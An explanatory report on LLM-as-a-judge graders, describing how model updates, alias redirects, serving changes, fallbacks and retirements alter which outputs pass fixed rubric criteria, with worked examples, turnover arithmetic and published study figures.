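# How updating or retiring a grader model changes which outputs pass fixed criteria

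## How a grader turns a written criterion into an enforced policy

A grader is a language model that decides whether, or how well, an output meets a written criterion. Much of the research literature calls it a judge and calls the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for "large language model"). Developers use graders to assess qualities that no program can check mechanically, such as whether a medical answer is safe. The criteria usually come as a list, called a rubric. A rubric's owner can keep it unchanged indefinitely but often can't keep the same grader, because companies release new models, withdraw old ones and sometimes change which model a given name refers to. A different model then applies the same criterion to the same kind of output.

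### From criterion to verdict

A criterion might read "the reply recommends seeing a doctor when symptoms are urgent". HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, has a similar one on emergency referral. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports an evaluation that reused HealthBench's grading prompt on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. It covered 3,474 overviews and 41,180 criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded each criterion in a separate request.

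The grading request contains the conversation, the reply, one criterion and instructions on the form of the answer. The grader generates text, and an ordinary program, the parser, extracts a verdict from it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework in which the grader must return a structured record with one of three labels (met, unmet or cannot assess) and a sentence or two of explanation.

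The criterion's wording does not settle every case. Suppose a user reports chest pain and a numb arm, and the reply suggests a pulled muscle and a visit to the doctor if the pain persists. The reply mentions a doctor, but only conditionally and too late. If a user has a mild cold and the reply doesn't mention doctors, the criterion is either trivially met or not applicable. The rubric's author may never have considered these cases, but the grader must return a result for each, and the software must then process it. In Autorubric, the user chooses whether a "cannot assess" is left out of the score or counts as zero. Parsers also have fallback rules. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between pairs of graders over which of two answers was better. Their program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not parse a first-round verdict.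 It did not log these failures, so nobody can tell how many of the votes came from a model.

### Three uses of a verdict

The most familiar use of a grader's verdicts is to compute a test score. The evaluator adds up the weights of the criteria the grader marks as met, divides by the total weight, and averages the results over many outputs to compare systems or decide whether a new version is fit to release.

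A verdict can also filter data. A pipeline generates many candidate outputs and keeps only those that pass, which become training examples or go on to the next stage of work. Automated research systems, for instance, have a grader score research proposals and pursue the best of them. A related practice uses rubrics to build preference data, which consists of pairs of a better and a worse answer from which a model learns. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions this practice in its review of earlier work.

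Gunjal and colleagues themselves used verdicts as a training reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts toward the kinds of answer that earned more. For each prompt the model wrote 16 answers and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In one variant the reward for an answer x was

r(x) = Σ w_j c_j(x) / Σ w_j

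where w_j is the weight of criterion j and c_j(x) is 1 if the grader finds it met and 0 if not. Essential criteria had weight 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings against pitfalls 0.9. On a rubric with one essential, two important, one optional and one pitfall criterion the weights sum to 3.6, so if the doctor criterion is the essential one, a changed verdict on it moves the reward by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up points in this way is common but not obligatory. Shahriari, Som and Song (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, with some criteria harder or more informative than others. Their reward still depends on the same verdicts.

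### The enforced policy

Whatever the use, what takes effect is the set of outputs that the grader passes. For grader version v, call this set the enforced policy:

P_v = {x : G_v(criterion, x) = pass}

G_v stands for the model together with its prompt, settings and parser. If the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, "pass" means a score at or above some threshold. The definition includes the prompt because rewording it can change the scores even if its meaning stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, paraphrased a scoring prompt for two versions of the open-weight model Mistral-Small. The standard deviation of the newer version's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the older version's scores hardly changed.

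P_v need not match what the criterion's writer meant. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade university students' chemistry answers against criteria that human graders had already applied, and it agreed with the humans on 78.0% of 819 decisions. Some of the mismatch can be systematic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a failure it calls "vacuous credit", in which graders give a criterion a high score even though the response lacks the information or action that the criterion requires. A grader with this fault could pass a reply that never mentions a doctor.

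Two graders with the same rubric therefore enforce different policies. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash each graded the reports of three research assistants against 931 criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of the individual verdicts and ranked the three systems in the same order. But OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with one grader and 0.771 with the other, so the choice of grader would determine whether it met a release threshold of 0.7.

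### Net change and turnover

Comparing two grader versions by pass rate can hide large changes in which replies pass. Suppose the old grader passes 700 of 1,000 replies under the doctor criterion, and the new one fails 90 of those 700 but passes 80 of the other 300. The pass rate drops only from 70% to 69%, even though 170 verdicts changed.

| | New grader passes | New grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
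| Old grader passes | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Old grader fails | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The pass rate moves from 70% to 69%, but 170 replies have a different verdict. Each of them is a flip, and the share of outputs that flip in either direction is the turnover, here 17%. The net change is only one percentage point because the flips in one direction nearly cancel those in the other. Pass rates of 70% and 69% are compatible with turnover anywhere from 1% (ten replies lose their pass and no others flip) to 61% (all 300 replies that used to fail now pass, and 310 that used to pass now fail).

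How much a change of grader matters depends on how the grades are used. An average test score may be little affected. But when the grades are used to filter training data, the new grader lets through 80 replies that the old one stopped. If those replies tell people with chest pain to wait and see, the training set has become worse in a way that the pass rate does not show.

Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry data contain a real case, though the prompt changed rather than the model. Adding five graded examples to the prompt raised agreement with the human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%, a net gain of 22 decisions. The new prompt corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors, so about 10.5% of the decisions changed while agreement rose by only 2.7 points.

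A flip may also be noise. Language models usually produce text by random sampling, and the same version can pass an output on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. The turnover between two runs of one version on the same outputs is the rerun floor, and turnover between versions means little without it. The arithmetic is simple if each output x has some probability π_v(x) of passing under version v and the runs are independent. Two runs of the same version then disagree on x with probability 2π_v(x)(1 − π_v(x)), which is 18% for an output that passes nine times in ten. (The set P_v then has a blurred edge. One can take it to hold the outputs that pass more often than not.) Subtract the average of the two versions' rerun floors from the expected turnover between them, and what remains is the average over all outputs of

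(π_old(x) − π_new(x))²

This is zero only if both versions give each output the same chance of passing. Because the difference is squared, turnover is also poor at detecting small shifts in one direction. If every output's chance of passing rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the pass rate rises by ten percentage points but turnover exceeds the floor by only one, so describing a change requires both measures.

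Zhang and Yang measured a floor of this kind for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Each model scored 220 machine-learning proposals, and Zhang and Yang compared which 66 made the top 30%. When GPT-5.5 scored the pool a second time, 18.2% of its selection changed. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 27.3% changed. Subtracting the instability that GPT-5.5 shows on its own leaves only about nine percentage points for the change of version. This estimate is approximate because GPT-5.4 was not rerun and versions differ in how noisy they are. On the same measure, Google's Gemma 3 changed 24% of its selection on a rerun, while Gemma 4 changed only 11%. The selection always has 66 members, so the net change is zero however many proposals trade places.

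### What else can move a pass rate

For a batch of outputs X, the pass rate is the share of X that falls inside P_v, the set of outputs that grader version v passes. A new grader can change the pass rate by scoring everything higher or lower, ranking outputs differently, or no longer distinguishing between them. The rate can also change under the same grader if the batch contains different outputs.

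Scores may change because somebody edited the rubric or the prompt around it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, kept the grader model fixed but gave it a stricter scoring prompt, and the scores shifted enough to disturb a monitor meant to track product quality. On a chart, this looks the same as a change of model. The team can look up its own prompt edits, but somebody else controls a hosted model.

Alternatively, the outputs may have changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" to describe a fixed grader losing agreement with human raters as the conversations it grades change. In the notation above, P_v is unchanged but X has shifted, perhaps into a region where P_v never matched the criterion well. For example, a grader that handled adult symptoms properly may start to err when users of a health assistant begin asking about their children. The term "judge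 drift" is easy to misread because the grader itself hasn't changed, and "drift" in the wider literature may refer to a change in either the grader or the outputs.

The remaining possible cause is random variation, which the rerun floor measures. Users cannot always reduce this randomness. OpenAI's interface rejected the sampling parameters that Zhang and Yang tried to set for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Isolating the effect of a grader change therefore requires grading the same outputs at least twice with each version, using the same prompt and parser.

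### Names, versions and silent changes

That comparison requires knowing which version did the grading, and a model's name does not always identify the version. Most users reach a grader through a provider's API, an interface that accepts a model name and a prompt and returns text. Some names refer to a snapshot, a specific version that the provider says it will keep fixed. Zhang and Yang called the dated snapshots "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". Other names are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer snapshot. The evaluation of Google's overviews lists its grader as "gpt-4.1", with no date, and a reader cannot tell from that name alone which snapshot returned the verdicts. Pinning means calling an exact version. API users have to trust the provider to keep that version fixed, and Zhang and Yang caution that a provider could change how it serves a dated snapshot without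 saying so, though they report no case of this. Someone who holds a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, can check that the file has not changed.

Providers also withdraw models. Deprecation is the notice that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement is the date after which the provider no longer serves it. A model can become unavailable partway through a study. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade student essays through Amazon's Bedrock service, first in Portuguese and then in English. Between the two rounds, the provider put Claude Sonnet 4 behind a "legacy" restriction. All twelve test requests that Sunkavalli had set up to catch changes were refused, and the study has no English scores from that model.

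A refused request is hard to miss, but other changes are silent in one of two senses. In the narrow sense, the provider moves an alias or alters a served model without announcing it, and the user's code runs as before. Li treats this as the central danger and simulates a "silent version bump" by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash himself. His experiments show what such a change would do to a monitor, but they don't measure how often providers make one.

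In the wider sense, the change is public but nobody measures its effect on verdicts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 under a new name and date, so any team that moved to it from GPT-5.4 knew it was changing models. Yet when Zhang and Yang applied the same acceptance threshold to both models' scores, 32.7% of the 220 proposals passed under one model and failed under the other. Some of those differences are rerun noise. A team that read the release notes, changed one line of configuration and saw its pipeline run without errors would not have learned that verdicts had changed.

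Sunkavalli uses "silent drift" more narrowly still, for a grader that becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with human scores stays the same, so the usual quality check misses the shift. He preregistered silent drift as a hypothesis, but the data went against it. All five version changes he tested altered how severely the grader scored, but in four of them agreement with human scores also changed, so a team that rechecked its grader against those scores would have had some warning.

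## How the model behind a grader's name changes

A provider can point a name to a newer model, withdraw the model, or change the software and hardware that run it. Resellers and gateways, which pass requests on to providers, can also make substitutions. For someone who depends on the verdicts, these changes differ mainly in how much warning they get, whether any requests fail, and whether the old grader is still available somewhere for comparison.

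### An alias moves to a newer snapshot

Providers offer aliases so that users can get newer models without editing their code. On 24 September 2024 Google released gemini-1.5-pro-002 and moved the alias gemini-1.5-pro-latest to it, according to the copy of Google's changelog in Apidog's *Google Gemini API*. Users can tell from the word "latest" that the alias will move, but not when.

Providers can also change which model a name refers to when the name doesn't include "latest". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being withdrawn, paired the name "gpt-4" with gpt-4-0613, a snapshot from June 2023. OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 in March 2023, before that snapshot existed, so the name must have referred to an earlier version first.

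Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, asked the GPT-4 versions from those two months whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, cites as an example of "dramatic performance drift". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model's behavior had changed, which is different from a loss of capability. For example, a model that cannot test for primes and always answers "prime" scores 80% on a test where 80% of the numbers are prime. If an update makes it always answer "not prime", its score drops to 20%, though it has lost no ability.

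The objection matters for anyone who wants to know whether GPT-4 got worse. It offers less reassurance to someone who uses a model as a grader, because the verdicts depend on the model's behavior rather than its capability. If the old version marks a criterion as met when the evidence is unclear and the new one marks it as unmet, different outputs pass even if both versions understand the criterion equally well.

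The study is also weaker evidence about silent changes than its fame suggests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the versions it compared were openly different. It shows how much two successive snapshots can differ, and so what a user of the alias would have experienced when the alias moved from one to the other.

A small step in the version number can change many of a model's answers. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, and asked each question ten times to separate real changes from sampling noise. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. These were small models answering exam questions, so the figures don't carry over directly to grading, but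 they suggest that an update described as minor in a changelog is still worth checking.

A provider may also retire an alias instead of pointing it to a newer model. OpenAI scheduled "gpt-4" to shut down together with gpt-4-0613 on 23 October 2026, after which requests to that name would fail. Some undated names have only ever referred to one snapshot, as far as OpenAI's lists show. OpenAI lists only one dated version of GPT-4.1, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, so that is probably the model that graded Google's AI Overviews under the name "gpt-4.1".

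### Google redirects a dated name

In May 2025 Google redirected the model name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a newer version, 05-06, although developers generally expect a dated name to keep referring to the same model. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the change on 6 May, near the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google's post launching the new version. He wrote that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required", and presented the switch as a benefit, with better coding and fewer function-calling errors at the same price.

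In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, his blog note on the launch, the programmer Simon Willison describes how easy it is to miss a change in the model behind a name. He maintains a tool for calling Gemini models and rushed out a release supporting the new name before reading to the end of Google's post. He objected to the idea that an identifier with a clear date in it could suddenly lead to a new model.

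A developer posting as H_Express made the same complaint at greater length on Google's developer forum, in a thread called *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. H_Express conceded that Google's documentation allowed preview models to change without notice, but argued that a date in a model's name signals a fixed version, whatever other label the name carries. The developer asked Google either to restore the March model or to promise that in future it would change the model only behind names containing "latest". Others in the thread disagreed, and one replied that preview models had never been stable and that nobody should expect them to be.

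Google had probably kept within its stated terms, but nothing visibly broke at the moment of the switch, and users discovered its effects one at a time. One developer reported that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another found that the model spent so many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) on reasoning that it hit the output limit before finishing its answer. A third, in a later part of *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, had spent hours looking for a fault in their own code. However, each response had a "modelVersion" field, which now read 05-06 for requests to 03-25. A pipeline that logged this field, and not only the verdicts, would have recorded the date of the switch.

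The redirection also didn't apply everywhere. Google sells access to Gemini through two services, the Gemini API and Vertex AI. A developer in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* sent identical requests to both dated names on Vertex AI, with randomness set as low as possible, and compared the text, token counts and probabilities. The results clearly differed, and the developer concluded that Vertex AI still served the March model. If so, two teams could have used the same rubric and dated model name that month but graded with different models. The tests came from one aggrieved user, but the results match the version names that the two services returned.

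Comparisons with earlier results also became harder. According to posts in the thread, the maintainers of the Aider coding benchmark found that they had miscalculated the cost of running the March model and could no longer rerun it to correct the figure. A team using the Gemini API would likewise have been unable to regrade its April outputs with its April grader.

The most serious complaint, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, came from a developer who wanted Google to restore settings that had let the app handle sensitive material with the user's consent. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but had not explained it when Techzine covered the story. A grader could have the same problem if its criteria concern accounts of abuse and the new model declines to process them. The model would then return a refusal instead of a verdict, and the parser's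 fallback rule, if it has one, would decide whether the output passes.

The thread's title was later changed to include a formal response from Google after eight days. In *Massive Regression*, another thread on the forum, a product manager for the Gemini API acknowledged that developers need "sufficient heads up" before a change. The manager promised that Google would give early notice of any switch and publish guidelines on the stability of model names when Gemini 2.5 became generally available.

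Google later redirected the May version too. A user noticed that answers from 05-06 had started to resemble those of the production model, gemini-2.5-pro, and asked about it in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*. The reply, apparently from Google, confirmed that 05-06 now led to gemini-2.5-pro and referred the user to the changelog. If someone had kept "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" in their configuration and followed each redirect by default, their grader would have changed at least twice within months of the date in the name.

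### The serving changes under the same name

A provider can keep the same model under the same name but run it differently. One common change is quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities from which the model picks each token. Providers also replace hardware, update the software that runs the model, and edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of each user's request.

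Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at 10 companies for more than four months to find out how often such changes happen. Each endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Every hour they sent a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its reply. From more than 1.7 million responses, they identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the companies.

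| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and keep it fixed, but a customer who rents one from a hosting company doesn't control which copy the company runs. The count also partly reflects the sample, because most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so rates allow a fairer comparison. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 a year. The other seven companies, which mainly host open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5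 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 a year. At the higher rate, a two-month project that relied on one endpoint would have roughly a one-in-six chance of at least one change.

Chauvin and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive. "Pervasive" is a strong word given that 160 of the 189 endpoints showed no change, though the average endpoint was observed for less than three months. The count of 37 changes could be too high or too low. Two of them also appeared on a paid version of the same endpoint, so there may have been only 35 separate events. But the survey counted only shifts that were large in absolute terms and far outside the endpoint's usual variation, so it would have missed subtler ones. It also covered only endpoints that return probabilities, and its ten companies did not include Anthropic or Google.

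For most of these events, nobody outside the provider knows what changed. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A detected change does not necessarily alter any verdicts. On one endpoint at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. When a small change in serving does shift the probabilities, it matters most for borderline outputs. If a grader always gives its most likely answer, a fall in its probability of "met" from 0.98 to 0.95 leaves the verdict unchanged, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.49 flips it. The number of borderline outputs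 depends on the criterion and the batch. The survey did not measure verdicts, so its rate of suspected changes is not a rate of flipped verdicts.

Changes to a system prompt are easier to describe because companies have sometimes admitted them. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 when xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Grok on X is a consumer product, but most graders run through an API, where the user writes most of the instructions.

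The distinction between product and API also mattered in April 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, which are tools built around its models. It said the API was unaffected. Verdicts could therefore have shifted for a team that graded through the Agent SDK but not for one that called the same model directly.

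Faults can also reach the API. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

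An intermittent fault like this complicates grading because it affects only part of a batch. A stray character can break the structured record the parser expects, and a badly chosen token can turn "met" into "unmet". If the team grades the same outputs again, some of the affected requests will reach an unaffected server and return a different verdict. The fault then looks like ordinary sampling noise and raises the rerun floor. A team that measured its floor in August 2025 might have overestimated it, and so dismissed a real difference between two versions as noise.

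### A fallback model answers

A request may also go to a different model because the usual one is busy, unavailable or too expensive. Chauvin and colleagues say providers might switch to lighter models during peak traffic or choose a model according to the kind of query, but they don't report a confirmed case. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement in its 2025 postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This commitment covers only one company, and outsiders have limited means of checking it.

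Substitution is easier at a gateway, a service that offers many providers' models through one interface. Chauvin and colleagues counted 813 endpoints for about 500 models on the gateway OpenRouter, so a single model name can correspond to several hosts. If a gateway sends one request to a host that runs the model at full precision and the next to a host that has quantized it, the grader changes between outputs, even though the model name in the user's code is correct for both.

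The user's own software can also change which model does the grading. Programmers often have it retry a failed request with a second model, which makes sense for a chat product that must always reply. In a grading pipeline, this mixes verdicts from two models that may apply the criteria differently. Suppose the second model handles 5% of requests and would disagree with the first on 17% of outputs. If failures are random, the switch changes about 0.85% of all verdicts, which may not matter. But failures are rarely random. If the first model times out on most long replies, the second model grades those replies, and any difference in how the two models treat length will look like a difference between long and short replies.

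Unlike a redirection, a fallback has no single date on which the grader changed. A team can identify the affected verdicts later only if it stored the name of the model that produced each one.

### The provider retires the model

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and at least three months' notice for specialized variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding. Models with "preview" in their names may get as little as two weeks. The company can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it. The dates below come from OpenAI's list as of 18 November 2026.

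| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | gpt-6.1-sol |
| GPT-5 mini | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | gpt-6.1-terra |
| GPT-5 nano | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | gpt-6-luna |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |
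| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | gpt-6-sol |

GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1 get the full six months, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions get only three. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. It doesn't mention a safety or compliance concern, and its examples of specialized variants don't include the models with the shorter period. A team that planned around the six-month promise for one of those models has half the time it expected to choose and test a new grader.

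These models matter because researchers have widely used them as graders. GPT-4.1 was the grader in the AI Overviews study, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in Gunjal and colleagues' training runs. After 14 January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat either procedure with the original grader through OpenAI's standard API, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. The prime-number comparison can no longer be repeated through the standard API either, because OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026. It scheduled the June snapshot to shut down in October.

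The recommended replacements deserve some caution. OpenAI proposes gpt-6-luna for all four models it retires in January, including two that it sold as smaller versions of the other two. A team that used GPT-4.1 for difficult criteria and GPT-4.1 mini for easy ones would end up with one grader for both if it followed this advice. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 from gpt-5.6-sol in August 2026 to gpt-6.1-sol by November, so a team that had already validated gpt-5.6-sol had to decide whether to start over. OpenAI does tell customers to run representative requests on both models before switching, and to compare outputs, latency and cost.

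Teams that have fine-tuned a grader (trained it further on their own examples) face a tighter schedule. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they were built on, and OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. From 6 January 2027, existing customers can't start new training jobs there. A team using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini will lose its grader eight days later.

Other parts of a grader can disappear too. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of its Evals platform, including the graders customers configured there, and its stored prompts for 30 November 2026. It advises customers to move their evaluations to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool, and to copy prompts into their own code. A team that keeps the same model could still get different verdicts if the move changes the prompt or parser.

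Preview models are retired with the least notice. A forum answer in *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND* quotes Google's rule that it will give at least two weeks' notice before deprecating them. *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Deprecated March 9*, a blog post from the vendor ModelsLab, reports that developers complained in March 2026 that Google had given them only 11 days to migrate.

An intermediary can also hide a model's retirement by redirecting requests for the old name so that they don't fail. In June 2026, when Google was about to withdraw the preview versions of two image models, the reseller APIYI began sending requests for the old names to the released versions. Its notice, *Nano Banana Pro / 2 redirected to the GA versions* (2026), told customers that the preview and released models were identical and that they didn't need to change anything. That may well have been true,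 but customers had only APIYI's word for it, and those who missed the notice had no reason to check because their code kept working.

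## What happens to verdicts when the grader is replaced

When a grader's name starts referring to a different model, its users need to know which verdicts have changed and whether any adjustment can restore the old ones. Zhang and Yang study this with a small mathematical model of grading that separates three kinds of change, which can look alike in an average score but need different remedies.

### A mathematical model of a grader

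In this model, the score that grader version v gives to output x is

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of numbers that rate x on each quality the grader considers. For a research proposal, these qualities might be soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w_v determine how much each quality counts, and w_v · z(x) is the weighted sum of the ratings. The offset b_v raises or lowers this sum by the same amount for every output. The function g_v converts the resulting total into the reported score, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

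Suppose a grader rates proposals only on soundness and novelty, weights those ratings by 0.7 and 0.3, and reports the sum with no offset or other adjustment. A proposal rated 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. The table shows this proposal and two others under the old grader and under three possible replacements, each of which changes one part of the formula.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old grader | New offset | New weights | Flatter g |
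|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6 |

If the pass mark is 6, the old grader passes A and B.

An origin change alters only the offset. With an offset of −0.5, every score drops by half a point and B fails, but the proposals stay in the same order. Lowering the pass mark to 5.5 restores the old verdicts.

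In an order change, the new grader gives some qualities more weight relative to others. With weights of 0.4 for soundness and 0.6 for novelty, B overtakes A. The average score falls by only 0.1, so a team watching the average would barely notice the change. But if the team uses the grader to pick the best proposal, it now gets B instead of A, and any pass mark that lets A through also lets B through.

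In a resolution change, g_v flattens, so different totals produce almost the same score. If g(t) = 6 + 0.1(t − 6), the old totals of 6.8, 6.2 and 5.7 become 6.08, 6.02 and 5.97, and a grader that reports whole numbers gives all three proposals a 6. All three pass, and nobody can recover their order from the scores.

Zhang and Yang prove that a single table can convert old scores to new ones if the new weights are the old weights multiplied by one positive number, because each new score can then be computed from the old score alone. If the proportions between the weights change and the outputs are varied enough, some pairs of outputs must switch order, and no such table exists. For example, two proposals rated (6, 6) and (7.5, 2.5) for soundness and novelty both score 6.0 with the old weights but score 6.0 and 4.5 with the new ones, and a table can't convert one old score into two different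 new scores.

Researchers can't observe the weights inside a real grader, so they have to infer the kind of change from the pattern of scores. The model also assumes that both versions rate each quality identically and differ only in how they use the ratings. Zhang and Yang's own data cast some doubt on this assumption.

### Three open-weight replacements

For their main experiment, Zhang and Yang used 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had scored the soundness of each submission, and the proposals came with lists of verified defects. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). The other 300 formed a wider pool, and the main comparisons for two of the three model families used 220 of them.

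The graders were three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Zhang and Yang had their own copies of the weights, so no provider could change a model during the study. They also preregistered each stage, fixing the prompts, code and planned analysis before any grader produced output for it. Both versions in a pair scored the same proposals with the same rubric.

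The shifts in the table are in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Separation, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 |
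| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter, inconclusive | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 |

The Qwen update comes closest to a pure origin change. The new version was more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, and it was more lenient toward weak, middling and strong proposals.

Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but its ranking of the pool changed. Zhang and Yang divided the pool into thirds by the reviewers' overall scores. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. These shifts largely cancelled out in the pool average. Even the clearer result on the anchors was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the study.

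Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so 86% of all pairs of proposals were tied. Yet its written explanations were specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, whereas its predecessor had found more in the clean ones. The new model could evidently tell the proposals apart, but its scores no longer reflected the differences, and spot-checking the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

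Mistral's average shift is statistically solid, but it is a poor summary of the change. On the anchors, both versions gave exactly the same score to 46% of proposals, and most of the rest moved up.

### How much of the selection changed

A pipeline that pursues only the best proposals depends on how the grader ranks them, so Zhang and Yang compared the top 30% here, as they had for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Every grader scored the proposals a second time to measure the rerun floor. They also computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the proposals in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

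| Version change | Rank correlation between versions | Same, on a rerun (old; new) | Top 30% replaced between versions | Same, on a rerun (old; new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 | 37% | 24%; 29% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 | 39% | 24%; 11% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 | 59% | 38%; 3% |

Mistral's update changed 59% of the selection, not far below the 70% expected between two random selections. But much of this instability was there before the update, since Mistral-Small 3.1 replaced 38% of its own selection on a rerun. The new version replaced only 3%, which is an artifact of tied scores. It gives nearly all proposals the same score, so a fixed tie-breaking rule picks most of the top 30%, and it picks the same ones each time.

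The published figures are not entirely consistent. Subtracting the average rerun floor from the replacement rates in the table leaves about 11 percentage points due to the version change for Qwen, 22 for Gemma and 39 for Mistral. Zhang and Yang give 12, 35 and 14, which would imply total replacement of about 38%, 52% and 34%. They don't explain the mismatch. In both sets of figures, each update changed the selection more than a rerun did, but it is unclear whether Gemma or Mistral changed more.

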